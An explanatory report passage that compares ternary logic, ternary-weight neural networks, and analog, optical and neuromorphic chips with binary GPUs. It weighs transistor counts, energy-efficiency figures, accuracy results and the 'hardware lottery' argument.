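A binary circuit compares its input with one threshold, a ternary circuit with two, and an R-level circuit with R − 1. *Ternary circuits* (Etiemble, 2019) therefore multiplies the hardware estimate by R − 1, which makes it proportional to R(R − 1)/ln R. This gives 2.9 for binary, 5.5 for ternary and 8.7 for base 4, so binary needs the least hardware.

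The extra factor is also an assumption, and multiplying by both R and R − 1 may count some hardware twice. But binary still needs less hardware if the amount per digit depends only on the number of thresholds, R − 1. The total is then proportional to (R − 1)/ln R, which is 1.44 for binary and 1.82 for ternary, or 26% more.

Actual circuits are a better test than the original formula, under which base 4 and binary are equally efficient. A published four-level inverter uses 10 transistors and three supply voltages, while two binary inverters handle the same two bits with 4 transistors in total and one supply voltage.

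Etiemble then counted the transistors in several ternary circuits and their binary equivalents. Both use carbon-nanotube transistors, which many ternary designs assume and which work in the same kinds of circuit as CMOS. A half adder adds two digits to give a sum and a carry, and a full adder also adds the carry from the previous digit.

| Circuit | Binary transistors | Ternary transistors | Ratio |
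|---|---|---|---|
| Inverter | 2 | 3 to 8 | 1.5 to 4 |
| Static memory cell | 6 | 8 to 14 | 1.3 to 2.3 |
| Half adder | 18 | 66 | 3.7 |
| Full adder | 36 | 124 | 3.4 |
| Multiplier (8 bits or 5 trits) | 2,382 | 6,190 | 2.6 |

For most of these circuits, ternary breaks even at a ratio of 1.58. For the multiplier, it breaks even at about 1, because five trits cover 243 values, nearly as many as the 256 that eight bits cover. The only ternary designs below 1.58 are inverters and memory circuits based on a three-transistor inverter, which needs an extra power supply and leaks current constantly.

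The ternary adders are large because they are mostly binary inside. Each one converts every input trit into binary signals that show which thresholds it exceeds, computes the result in binary logic, and converts it back to three levels.

The multiplier figure probably makes ternary look worse than it is. Etiemble uses the digits 0, 1 and 2, where 2 × 2 produces a carry, so the circuit has more to add. Balanced ternary uses the digits −1, 0 and 1, whose products never carry, although its adders must handle a carry of −1 as well as 0 and 1. Transistor counts are also only a rough guide to area and power. Etiemble relied on them because there were hardly any ternary chips to measure.

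*Tekum* (Hunhold, 2025), a proposal for a ternary number format, cites a ternary adder that needs about 62% more circuitry than a binary one, after allowing for the extra information in a trit. By the same method, Etiemble's full adder needs 117% more.

### Producing the middle voltage

In CMOS, the highest and lowest voltages come directly from the power supply and ground. Designers can produce a middle voltage in two ways. They can add a second supply at half the voltage, with its own wiring to the gates, or they can connect the output to the supply and ground at once through equal resistances, so that it settles halfway. *The Prospects for Multivalued Logic* (Smith, 1981) describes a CMOS inverter of the second type.

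With that method, current flows from supply to ground for as long as the output stays at the middle level, so the circuit loses CMOS's advantage of using almost no power when it isn't switching. Suppose a billion gates on a chip are at the middle level, and each lets through a millionth of an amp at 0.7 volts. Together they use 700 watts, as much as an H100's entire power budget.

Smith wrote that, apart from laboratory curiosities, no simple device could restore a signal to one of more than two levels. Nearly forty years later, Etiemble found that ternary designs still relied on a second power supply or a constant current.

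Supporters of ternary also argue that it needs fewer wires, since 41 trits carry as much information as 64 bits. That would be valuable, because wires use much of a chip's energy. But the saving applies only to the wires between circuits, and ternary circuits are larger and need more wiring inside them.

The wires between circuits may not save energy either. A wire that changes voltage loses energy in proportion to the square of the change. Suppose that neighbouring levels are one step apart in both systems, that the data are random, and that a separate supply provides the middle level:

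- A binary wire changes by one step half the time, so the average squared change is 0.5 per bit.
- A ternary wire changes by one step 4 times in 9 and by two steps 2 times in 9. The average squared change is 4/9 + 4 × 2/9 = 1.33 per trit, or 0.84 per bit.

The ternary wire uses 68% more energy per bit than the binary wire. Fitting all three levels into the binary voltage range would cut its energy per bit to 58% below binary's, but it would also halve the gap between levels, which reduces the noise margin. If binary could work with that smaller gap, it would again use less energy than ternary.

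### Setun and Huawei

Nikolai Brousentsov's group at Moscow State University designed Setun, the first working ternary computer, in the late 1950s. In *Development of ternary computers at Moscow State University*, Brousentsov, Maslov and colleagues explain that they built its logic from small magnetic cores and diodes because vacuum tubes were unreliable and transistors unobtainable. They report that ternary elements of this kind were faster and more reliable than binary ones and needed less equipment and power. Setun used balanced ternary, which needs no separate sign and lets a program round a number by dropping its last digits.

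The first Setun was ready in December 1958, two years after the project began. Soviet industry made about 50 before officials stopped production in 1965, despite unfilled orders. Brousentsov and colleagues say that the binary computer that replaced Setun performed no better and cost more than 2.5 times as much. That is the designers' own account, and the two machines probably differed in much more than their number base.

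Setun's numbers had 18 trits, which gives 54 on the base-times-digits measure. Binary needs 29 bits for the same range, which gives 58, a small theoretical advantage for ternary. According to Hayes, however, Setun stored each trit in a pair of magnetic cores, which could have held two bits. If so, each number took 36 cores when a binary machine would have needed 29, and the advantage was lost. The designers' history doesn't mention this. The designers completed one more ternary computer, Setun 70, in 1970, and later reproduced its architecture in software on binary machines.

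Ternary logic attracted new attention in 2025, when a Huawei patent application from 2023 became public. It describes gates that raise or lower a ternary digit by one, with the stated aim of using fewer transistors and less power than earlier ternary circuits. To be useful in AI chips, such gates would also have to beat binary ones. A patent application doesn't require a working chip, and Huawei does not appear to have published measurements of one.

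### Memory cells and data links

Extra levels are worthwhile when many cells can share the circuits that tell the levels apart, as in flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives. Each flash cell holds a value as an amount of electric charge. Four levels of charge store 2 bits per cell, eight store 3, and sixteen store 4. Several manufacturers launched drives with sixteen-level cells in 2018. Ternary logic lacks this advantage because every gate needs its own sensing circuits.

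Etiemble notes that multi-level flash is denser and cheaper than binary flash, but writes more slowly, uses more power and wears out sooner. The returns also diminish, since going from eight levels to sixteen halves the gap between levels but adds only a third more capacity. Hitachi, NEC and others built multi-level versions of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, in the 1980s and 1990s, but companies then stopped presenting such chips.

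Data links between chips can also benefit from using more than two signal levels, because a chip has limited room for connections and each wire needs only one transmitter and one receiver. GDDR7, a graphics-card memory standard from 2024, sends data at three voltage levels. Two successive signals have nine possible combinations, enough for 3 bits, so each signal carries 1.5 bits instead of 1. Many fast links between servers use four levels. In all these cases the chips convert the data back to binary before computing with it.

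### Ternary weights on binary chips

A neural network can use three-valued weights without any ternary circuits. *BitNet* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by Microsoft researchers, limits each weight to −1, 0 or +1. It divides the weights in a matrix by their average absolute value and rounds each result to the nearest of these three values. For example, the weights 0.9, −0.2, 0.4 and −1.3 have an average absolute value of 0.7, and become 1, 0, 1 and −1.

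If the inputs are 3, 5, 2 and 1, the chip calculates 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, then multiplies by 0.7 to get 2.8. Apart from that one multiplication, it only adds, subtracts or skips inputs.

The original weights give 1.2, so rounding can cause a large error. BitNet therefore rounds the weights throughout training, so that the network learns weights that still work after rounding. The training software also keeps a high-precision copy of every weight, because the adjustments are too small to change a ternary weight. The savings therefore come when the finished model runs.

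Wang and colleagues trained ternary and 16-bit models of the same sizes on 100 billion tokens. Compared with the 16-bit model, the ternary model's average score on seven language tests was 1.2 points lower at 700 million weights, 0.8 lower at 1.3 billion, and 0.5 higher at 3 billion. At 3 billion weights, the ternary model also ran 2.7 times as fast on a GPU as the 16-bit model and used 3.6 times less memory.

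The larger test was BitNet b1.58 2B4T, named for the 1.58 bits of information in a trit, its 2 billion weights and its 4 trillion training tokens. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares it with small conventional models such as Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| | BitNet b1.58 2B4T | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 billion | 1.5 billion |
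| Memory for weights | 0.4 GB | 2.6 GB |
| Average test score | 54.2 | 55.2 |
| Time per token on a laptop processor | 29 ms | 65 ms |
| Estimated energy | 0.028 J | 0.347 J |

The 6.5-fold saving in memory is relative to 16-bit weights, which few operators would use on a small device. Rounded to 4 bits, Qwen's weights take up 0.7 GB, 1.75 times as much as BitNet's, but the rounded versions score three or four points lower than BitNet. The energy figures are estimates for the arithmetic and exclude reading the weights from memory, which usually takes far more energy.

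Binary memory can store trits efficiently. A byte has 256 states and five trits have 243, so five ternary weights fit in one byte, at 1.6 bits each, close to the theoretical minimum of 1.585. Hunhold argues that ternary hardware deserves another look because memory bandwidth, not arithmetic, now limits most computing. But for ternary weights, ternary memory chips would reduce memory traffic by only about 1% compared with this packing.

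Vaidhya, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Spectra 1.1*, studied how ternary models improve with size. They trained models with up to 1.1 billion weights on up to 150 billion tokens and fitted a formula for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

Loss ≈ 2.19 + 4.73/N^0.32 + 5.18/D^0.81

N is the number of weights in millions and D the number of training tokens in billions. Because the data term shrinks faster, the paper concludes that extra data helps ternary models more than extra weights. By its formula, this is true only when data is scarce. For a model with a billion weights, doubling the data from 20 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.20, and doubling the weights lowers it by 0.10. Starting from 150 billion tokens, doubling the data lowers the loss by only 0.04, while doubling the weights still lowers it by 0.10.

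This suggests that larger ternary models would keep improving, but neither group trained one with as many as 4 billion weights, and leading models are far larger.

Converting a trained large model to ternary still loses a lot of accuracy. In *QTEA*, Guo, George and colleagues (2026) round all the weights to three values, then add 8-bit corrections to the 1.25% that matter most. On a 14-billion-weight version of Qwen, this scored 52.7 on average, against 45.1 for the best earlier ternary method and 68.2 for the original model. With a 70-billion-weight model, their software generated each token 7.2 times as fast on an Nvidia H200 as with 16-bit weights.

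The software replaces most of the arithmetic with lookups. It takes the inputs five at a time and first builds a table of the sums that five ternary weights could produce from them. There are 243 such sums, but the software calculates only about half, because the rest are the same numbers with the opposite sign. Each byte of packed weights then points to the right entry in the table. The chip can reuse the table for every row of the matrix, often thousands of them.

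Guo and colleagues also estimated what a custom chip could gain from this method, using a 22-nanometre process. Excluding on-chip memory, the computing logic would take about 80% of the area of a conventional 16-bit design. On average, the chip would run 3.8 times as fast and use 69% less energy. They describe these as architecture-level estimates, which do not fully account for wiring or the power used by the clock.

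The area saving is modest partly because the inputs are still 16-bit floating-point numbers, and it can be much larger with 8-bit integers. In *TernScope*, Wu, Ou and colleagues (2026) designed a ternary-weight chip for finding growths in medical images, and they estimate that its grid of arithmetic units takes 88% less area than the grid in an 8-bit design. This estimate is also calculated from a circuit design, and the network has only 250,000 weights.

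Both designs use ordinary binary logic. Ma and colleagues note that current GPUs are not designed for ternary weights and would need dedicated circuits to get the full benefit. GPU makers could add those circuits to their existing binary designs, as they did for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

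## What do analog, optical and brain-inspired chips gain and lose?

Analog chips can multiply numbers inside the memory that stores them, so a network's weights never have to move. But they are less precise, and they use much of their energy converting signals to digital and back. IBM's analog chip HERMES, in the mode its designers used for their accuracy tests, does nearly as much 8-bit arithmetic per joule as Nvidia's H100 and about a quarter as much as Nvidia's current GPU, Rubin. Optical chips are very fast, but their lasers need much more power as the matrices they multiply grow. Brain-inspired chips save energy when most of their inputs are inactive, which is rarely true in a large language model.

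### Multiplying with currents

A crossbar is a grid of wires with a memory cell at every crossing. Each cell stores a weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The chip applies the inputs as voltages to the rows and reads the outputs as currents from the columns. Two laws of electricity do the arithmetic:

- Ohm's law multiplies. The current through a cell is its conductance times the voltage across it.
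- Kirchhoff's current law adds. The currents that flow into a column leave it as one combined current.

In the earlier example, a layer's weight matrix has the rows (2, −1) and (3, 4), and its input is (5, 2). If one unit of input is 0.1 volts and one unit of weight is 1 microsiemens (µS) of conductance, then one unit of output is 0.1 microamps (µA), and the inputs become 0.5 and 0.2 volts. A conductance can't be negative, so the first output needs one column for its positive weight and another for its negative weight.

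- First output, positive column: 2 µS × 0.5 V = 1.0 µA
- First output, negative column: 1 µS × 0.2 V = 0.2 µA
- Second output: 3 µS × 0.5 V + 4 µS × 0.2 V = 2.3 µA

Subtracting the second current from the first leaves 0.8 µA. The outputs are therefore 8 and 23, as on a digital chip.

A crossbar does all its multiplications at once, and a larger grid takes hardly any longer. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes HERMES, a chip with 64 crossbars of 256 rows and 256 columns each. One crossbar does 65,536 multiply-accumulates in a single step.

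HERMES stores its weights in phase-change memory, a material that conducts well when crystalline and badly when glassy. Pulses of current heat it and switch it between the two states, or leave it somewhere in between. Other designs use flash memory or resistive memory, in which a thin conducting filament forms and breaks. All three keep their contents without power. The chip never has to fetch a weight, a step that on an ordinary chip can take hundreds of times the energy of the multiplication.

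This works only for weights that stay fixed. Today's language models are transformers, networks with a step called attention that multiplies matrices just computed from the user's text. The design in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) therefore uses digital circuits for attention, as other analog designs do.

### Converters

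The rest of the machine is digital, so every crossbar needs converters on both sides. In HERMES, an input converter (DAC) turns each 8-bit number into a voltage pulse whose length represents the number. An output converter (ADC) turns the resulting current back into a number. IBM's output converters do this by counting how many times the current fills a small capacitor.

The sums that reach the output converter can span a wide range. If a column adds 256 products of an 8-bit input (at most 255) and a 4-bit weight (at most 15), the sum can reach 256 × 255 × 15 = 979,200, which takes 20 bits to record exactly. An 8-bit converter has only 256 levels, so covering that range would put them about 3,825 apart, the size of the largest single product. In practice, positive and negative products mostly cancel and the sums stay small, so designers give the converter a narrower range and accept that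 it will cut off the occasional extreme value.

An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) that distinguishes more levels needs more energy and chip area. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, describe an "ADC wall", where conversion takes more energy and area than the analog computation itself. A larger crossbar needs fewer converters per multiplication, since doubling the rows and columns quadruples the multiplications but only doubles the converters. But it also puts more products on each wire, so each converter has to cover a wider range.

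An ideal analog chip would pass signals from layer to layer and convert them to digital only at the end. But then the errors from every layer would add up.

### Noise and drift

Writing a weight into a phase-change cell is imprecise, so HERMES sends a pulse, measures the result, adjusts the next pulse and repeats, up to 30 times. It stops once the value is within 5 counts of the target, on a scale of 80 or 160 counts depending on how many cells share the weight.

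The stored value then drifts. Le Gallo and colleagues give the conductance G at time t as:

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−ν)

Here t₀ is the time of the first measurement and ν is a small number that varies from cell to cell. Suppose one cell has a ν of 0.05 and another 0.06, and both are first measured at one second. A day later, the first retains 57% of its conductance and the second 51%. The chip can correct the average loss by multiplying its outputs by a constant, but a constant that corrects the first cell leaves the second 11% too low.

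Le Gallo and colleagues found that all these errors together make HERMES about as accurate as a digital chip with 8-bit inputs and outputs and 3- to 4-bit weights. A small image-recognition network with 1.9 million weights still reached 92.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard test of sorting photographs into ten categories, against 93.67% in software. The designers had trained the network with simulated noise so that it would tolerate errors. They also sent the data between layers through a separate chip on the test board, because HERMES couldn't do this itself.

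Large language models are more fragile. Karfakis and Gupta simulated Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights, on resistive-memory crossbars with 6-bit output converters. Its average score on four multiple-choice tests fell from 74.4% to 27.0%, barely better than guessing, within a day of the crossbars being programmed. One cause is outliers among the weights and outputs, which are also a problem in INT8. The largest weight sets the scale for a whole crossbar, so a typical weight is small compared with the noise.

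Their remedy is to mix the numbers before storing them. If a crossbar's four outputs are 8, 0, 0 and 0, the method subtracts each number from the sum of the other three and halves the result, giving −4, 4, 4 and 4. The converter then needs only half the range, so its steps can be half as large. Repeating the calculation gives back 8, 0, 0 and 0.

The operator mixes the weights in advance so that the crossbar produces the mixed outputs directly, and a digital circuit then reverses the mixing. Together with two similar adjustments, this brought Phi-4 back to 72.2% without retraining and added less than 1% to the number of operations. Smaller language models recovered less.

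The result is encouraging, but it comes from a simulation. The largest analog chip in a recent comparison by IBM researchers holds 76 million weights, less than a hundredth as many as Phi-4 has.

### Why training is harder than inference

Training rewrites the weights after every batch, while inference only reads them. At the pulse lengths that Le Gallo and colleagues report, 30 rounds of writing and checking take roughly 14 to 21 milliseconds for one 256-by-256 crossbar. In that time the crossbar could do at least 25,000 matrix-vector multiplications. An operator who loads a model once and runs it for months will hardly notice this delay, but it matters for training. Ulmann and colleagues report that rewriting also takes a lot of energy and wears the cells out.

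The adjustments are also too small for the cells to store. A cell with 16 levels can't hold a change of a thousandth of its range. Developers who train ternary models keep a high-precision copy of every weight for the same reason.

Analog circuits also make standard training harder. Training works out how much each weight contributed to an error by sending the error backwards through the network, using the same weights and the slope of each function the network applied. If the forward and backward circuits don't match exactly, the weight adjustments come out wrong. Doing the backward part digitally avoids this but requires converters between every pair of layers.

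Some researchers propose training methods that suit analog hardware better, such as equilibrium propagation. The circuit settles into its lowest-energy state twice, once freely and once with its outputs nudged towards the right answer. Each weight changes according to the difference in voltage across its own cell between the two states, so no error signal has to travel back through the network, and the imperfections of the cells matter much less.

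Most developers of analog chips aim at inference instead. Ulmann and colleagues say inference can account for over 90% of a model's energy and cost at scale, though Mamaluy and colleagues expect training to remain a very large share. Even for inference, every analog chip has its own errors, so a trained model doesn't copy perfectly from one to another, and each chip may need its own calibration or fine-tuning.

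### Stacking the weights in flash

Capacity has been the other weakness of analog chips. HERMES holds 4.2 million weights on 144 square millimetres. At that density, a model with 70 billion weights would need about 3,000 times the area of an H100.

In November 2026, researchers from IBM and the memory maker Micron reported a much denser design in *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026). They bonded a logic chip to a wafer of flash memory, whose cells are stacked in dozens of layers. The prototype holds 24 million weights, or 4.8 million per square millimetre. At that density, 70 billion weights would take up about 18 times the area of an H100. Storing the weights this way would leave an accelerator's fast memory free for users' conversations.

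The team tested it with an image-recognition network of 11 million weights:

| Test | Flash chip | Software |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 95.96% | 96.39% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 76.57% | 79.80% |

The drop is larger on the harder test. The chip did 4.2 trillion operations per joule with 8-bit inputs, at an accuracy equivalent to 3-bit weights. That figure covers only the matrix multiplications, because software did everything between them.

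The chip also gives up speed for density. The 48 tested layers share one set of converters, so the chip can use only one layer at a time. Each layer takes 360 billionths of a second, and a pass through all of them takes about 17 millionths. The prototype does 0.58 trillion operations per second per square millimetre, about a quarter of what an H100 does in 8-bit arithmetic. Narayanan and colleagues expect to improve on this by removing circuits that only the prototype needs.

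Some smaller chips are more efficient. The comparison by Narayanan and colleagues includes a resistive-memory chip from 2025 that reached 20.7 TOPS/W, but it stored only 64,000 weights and recognised handwritten digits. Large analog networks usually rely on hardware outside the analog chip. In a 2023 test, IBM stored a speech-recognition model's 45 million weights on more than 140 million phase-change cells. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* notes that the chip lacked the digital processors and working memory that a commercial product would need.

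### Multiplying with light

In an optical processor, a modulator dims a laser beam according to the input, and the beam passes through an element that transmits a fraction equal to the weight. If the input is 0.6 and the weight is 0.5, 0.3 of the original light reaches the photodetector. The photodetector adds up the light from many beams and turns it into a current. The signal then needs an amplifier and an output converter, as in a crossbar.

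Light can carry signals at tens of billions of pulses a second, and an optical chip can produce a result in under a billionth of a second, but optical chips are hard to scale up. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025), from IBM and the universities of Heidelberg and Münster, modelled three common designs along with the electronics they need.

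The first is an optical crossbar with N inputs and N outputs. Each input beam splits among the N outputs, so each output gets 1/N of it. Simple couplers that merge N beams into one channel then keep 1/N of each, so a detector receives only 1/N² of each input's light, or 1/4,096 for N = 64. The sum of many positive and negative products grows only as √N, so the laser power per input has to grow as N²/√N, or N^1.5.

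At a billion inputs a second, the study's formula gives about 50 milliwatts of light per input for N = 32 and 140 milliwatts for N = 64. Lasers on a chip typically supply up to about 100 milliwatts. At N = 64, the 64 lasers would together emit 9 watts of light and, at about 9% efficiency, use about 100 watts of electricity. The processor would do 8 trillion operations a second, which works out to 0.08 TOPS/W.

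The second design sends the light through a mesh of adjustable splitters. Each one loses only about 5% of the light, but a beam may cross N + 1 of them for an N × N matrix. About 3% of the light is left after 65 splitters and 0.5% after 101, so the remaining light falls exponentially as the matrix grows. Splitters that lose less light would help a great deal.

The third gives each input its own colour. Microrings, tiny loops that each respond to one colour, pass on a chosen fraction of it. This avoids the crossbar's merging loss, but every colour needs a band of frequencies about ten times as wide as the input rate, or the ring distorts the signal. At 10 billion inputs a second, that is 100 gigahertz per colour. A typical ring's response repeats about every 1,000 gigahertz, so only ten colours fit. Slowing the inputs to a billion a second makes room for about a hundred.

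The electronics limit all three designs. For 8-bit signals at 10 billion a second, the study's figures imply about 40 milliwatts for each input converter, 30 for each amplifier and 130 for each output converter. A 100-by-100 processor would need 20 watts for these parts and do 200 trillion operations a second. That limits it to 10 trillion operations a second per watt (TOPS/W), even without counting laser power.

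| Processor | TOPS/W | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| IBM HERMES | 9.76 | Electronic chip, fast mode |
| Lightmatter processor | 0.81 | Optical and electronic chip |
| Microring banks | at most 15 | Simulation |
| Splitter meshes | at most 10 | Simulation |
| Optical crossbars | at most 0.4 | Simulation |

The 2025 processor from the American company Lightmatter has four cores that multiply 128-by-128 matrices. Light only distributes the inputs, while electronic circuits apply the weights and add up the results. The processor is one of the most complete optical systems so far, but it is about a third as efficient as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic.

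The simulated figures are based on a signal about 50 times stronger than the noise, which makes an optical processor about as accurate as a digital one with 4-bit weights. Each extra bit of precision would take roughly twice as much light.

Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues recommend using light for only part of a network. They ran the first layer of an image-classification network on an optical multiplier and the later, larger layers on HERMES. The combination classified 97.7% of the test cases correctly, about one percentage point less than a digital system. They don't report its energy use. Optical processors look more useful where speed matters most or the signal is already light, for example behind an optical sensor.

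### Computing with spikes

Each artificial neuron on a neuromorphic chip keeps a running total, which leaks away over time. When a pulse, or spike, arrives, the neuron adds the weight of the connection it came through. When the total reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out its own spike and starts again from zero.

Suppose the threshold is 10, half the total leaks away at each step, and the neuron has two inputs with weights 6 and 5.

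- Step 1: the first input spikes, and the total is 6.
- Step 2: 3 is left, the second input spikes, and the total is 8.
- Step 3: 4 is left, the first input spikes again, and the total reaches 10. The neuron fires.

The chip did three additions and needed no multiplications except for the leak. If neither input had spiked, it would have done almost nothing.

IBM's TrueNorth, from 2014 and since retired, had a million neurons and 256 million connections and used only 65 milliwatts. According to Katti and colleagues, the most advanced spiking chips now are Intel's Loihi 2, rated at 15 trillion operations per joule (TOPS/W), and SpiNNaker2, rated at 6.4 trillion and sold by SpiNNcloud Systems. TrueNorth was rated at 400 billion operations per joule, but that figure isn't directly comparable because it counts spikes crossing a connection.

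All three are ordinary digital CMOS chips, so their savings depend on how much work they can skip, as Mamaluy and colleagues point out. For the earlier layer with 4,096 inputs, a GPU does 67 million multiply-accumulates, while a neuromorphic chip does 1.3 million additions if 2% of the inputs spike. But in a transformer nearly every input is nonzero, so there is little to skip. A chip that represents an 8-bit value by a number of spikes may also need up to 255 spikes for a single input, and must repeat the additions for each spike.

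Memory is another obstacle for spiking chips, which store their weights on the chip, where each bit takes up much more room than in the memory beside a GPU. On rated speed alone, 58 Loihi 2 chips would match one H100 and use 130 watts instead of 700. Katti and colleagues still think data centres are unlikely to install spiking chips alongside GPUs soon, because the chips can't yet handle many users' requests together and lack the software. Networks of spiking neurons are also hard to train, and developers usually train them on GPUs before moving them to the chip.

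Brain-inspired chips fit better in small devices that monitor a changing scene. An event camera reports only the pixels whose brightness has changed, so its output is already sparse. A drone or robot also can't carry a 700-watt processor. Katti and colleagues cite an insect-sized drone that uses Intel's first Loihi chip to turn camera signals into flight commands, and a SpiNNaker system that recognises routes through vegetation as ants do. These tasks need far smaller networks than a chatbot does.

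For large models, Katti and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal that uses the timing of spikes and simple lookup tables to imitate transformers with 10,000 times fewer computational resources. The figure is a theoretical saving, not an energy measurement on a working chip.

### Comparing the efficiency figures

The 9.76 TOPS/W that people usually quote for the HERMES chip comes from its fast mode, which handles all combinations of positive and negative inputs and weights in one reading. The accurate mode takes four readings and reaches only 2.48 TOPS/W. Le Gallo and colleagues ran all their accuracy tests in the accurate mode, so the 9.76 TOPS/W figure does not apply to the chip's 92.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

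Katti and colleagues compare these figures with 5.65 TOPS/W for the H100, which is also inflated. It uses a speed from Nvidia's H100 data sheet that is doubled by assuming sparsity (skipped numbers). Without the doubling, the H100 gets 2.8 TOPS/W, only slightly better than HERMES.

Rubin does far more. Nvidia's June 2026 data sheet lists 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit floating-point operations a second without skipping numbers, and assumes 1,800 watts per GPU in one comparison. That works out to 9.7 TOPS/W, or 19.4 with 4-bit numbers.

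| Chip | TOPS/W | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| HERMES, fast mode | 9.76 | 8-bit inputs, less accurate analog weights |
| HERMES, accurate mode | 2.48 | 8-bit inputs, weights equivalent to 3–4 bits |
| IBM–Micron flash chip | 4.2 | 8-bit inputs, weights equivalent to 3 bits |
| Nvidia H100 | 2.8 | 8-bit |
| Nvidia Rubin | 9.7 | 8-bit |
| Nvidia Rubin | 19.4 | 4-bit |

The analog chips combine 8-bit inputs with weights equivalent to 3 or 4 bits, so the fair comparison lies somewhere between the two Rubin rows. The comparison also depends on the number format, because Rubin performs only 250 trillion operations a second in INT8, the integer format that analog researchers usually use. That would be 0.14 TOPS/W. Nvidia has evidently moved nearly all of its low-precision arithmetic to floating-point formats.

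Rubin's real efficiency may be somewhat lower. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts its power at 2,300 watts, which would give 7.6 TOPS/W in 8-bit arithmetic at the same speed. Nvidia's figures for a whole site with 40,000 GPUs and 100 megawatts of power work out to 7 TOPS/W. Rubin's highest 4-bit rating, 50 quadrillion operations a second, still relies on sparsity, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

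The GPU figures include the power for memory, but the analog ones cover only matrix multiplication. HERMES is less efficient when its digital steps are counted too. One step of its image-captioning network took 5.24 millionths of a joule. The whole network has 4.1 million weights, so at two operations per weight, the step involved at most 8.2 million operations, which works out to at most 1.6 TOPS/W.

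Analog researchers can fairly object that HERMES is a 14-nanometre prototype, while Nvidia builds Rubin on a 3-nanometre-class process after decades of refinement. An analog chip with the same investment would be better than HERMES, but how much better is uncertain because converters and memory cells don't necessarily improve with each new process the way digital logic does.

### Designing the model for the chip

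Supporters' strongest reply is that today's models were developed for GPUs, and that models designed together with analog chips would suit those chips much better. Some evidence supports this. IBM researchers trained language models on billions of tokens with simulated analog errors. One model, based on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, averaged 79.7% on a set of tests when run on simulated crossbars, against 72.9% without the extra training. Karfakis and Gupta reached 78.4% with their mixing method and no extra training, so developers may not need to redesign or retrain every model.

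They also cite studies projecting that an analog system could be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's A100, provided the whole model fits on the chips. If binary chips have become 40% more efficient each year since the A100's release in 2020, the analog system would be about 5 to 19 times as efficient as a 2026 chip. That would still be a large advantage, but the projections assume complete systems that nobody has built.

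Mamaluy and colleagues argue that the big opportunity is to replace the thousands of transistor switches in a digital multiplication with a few movements of charge. They think this could cut the energy to between 1 and 100 femtojoules per operation. HERMES in its accurate mode uses about 400, and Mamaluy and colleagues say reaching that range would take transistors designed for analog work.

*Physical Foundation Models* (2026) goes furthest, proposing to give up programmability and build one trained model permanently into an analog device. It argues that much inference hardware doesn't need to run anything else, because one general model can now handle many tasks without further training. Such a device would avoid the overhead of rewriting weights and wouldn't need the circuits that do it. But the owner would have to buy new hardware to correct, update or replace the model.

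## What does a new chip need besides a better device?

A new chip needs software that runs existing models at close to its rated speed, and enough sales to pay for its design. Its maker also has to compete with much larger companies for factory capacity and memory. Nvidia's successful rivals made binary chips and had at least one very large customer. In 2026, AI coding agents made the software much cheaper to write, which helps companies that already sell digital chips more than those developing a new kind of device.

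### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

The main example is neural networks. Researchers had backpropagation, the standard training method, by the 1980s and had used it to train image-recognition networks by 1989. Neural networks won wide acceptance only after 2010, because ordinary processors had been slow at multiplying matrices. Companies built special neural-network chips in the 1980s and 1990s, but these had no shared software and too few buyers. The chip that finally worked was the GPU, originally developed for video games. According to Hooker, a Google project in 2012 used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, and a year later researchers did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

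Special-purpose chips can also hold back newer ideas. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017, include steps that aren't matrix multiplications. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs.

The transformer is a harder case to judge. Earlier language models read a sentence one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the one before. A transformer compares all the words at once with matrix multiplications, which a GPU does in parallel. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, reported a score of 28.4 on a standard English-to-German translation test after 3.5 days of training on eight GPUs, more than 2 points above the best earlier result. On English to French, the transformer beat every earlier single model with less than a quarter of the computation used to train the previous best one.

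That comparison of training computation favours designs that keep a GPU busy. The paper estimated computation by multiplying the training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each GPU. If a model left the GPU idle half the time, its estimate would therefore include the idle half. The higher score is some evidence that the idea was better, but the experiment can't separate the idea's merit from its fit with the hardware.

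Later comparisons show more clearly that hardware can make a method slower even when it needs less computation. A graph neural network passes information along links between items. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a transformer is a graph neural network in which every word links to every other. For 1,000 words, a transformer makes a million comparisons, while a graph network with ten links per word would make only 10,000. Yet graph networks are orders of magnitude slower to train on current hardware, because they have to collect scattered items from memory, which the matrix units can't speed up.

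Mamba, a rival to the transformer, reads text in order and keeps a fixed-size summary. Its first version relied on a scan, an operation similar to keeping a running total. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a scan can't use the matrix units, which provide most of an accelerator's speed. The designers then found a way to do this kind of calculation by multiplying matrix blocks. Their new version, Mamba-2, trains 2 to 8 times faster, according to *DeMa* (2026).

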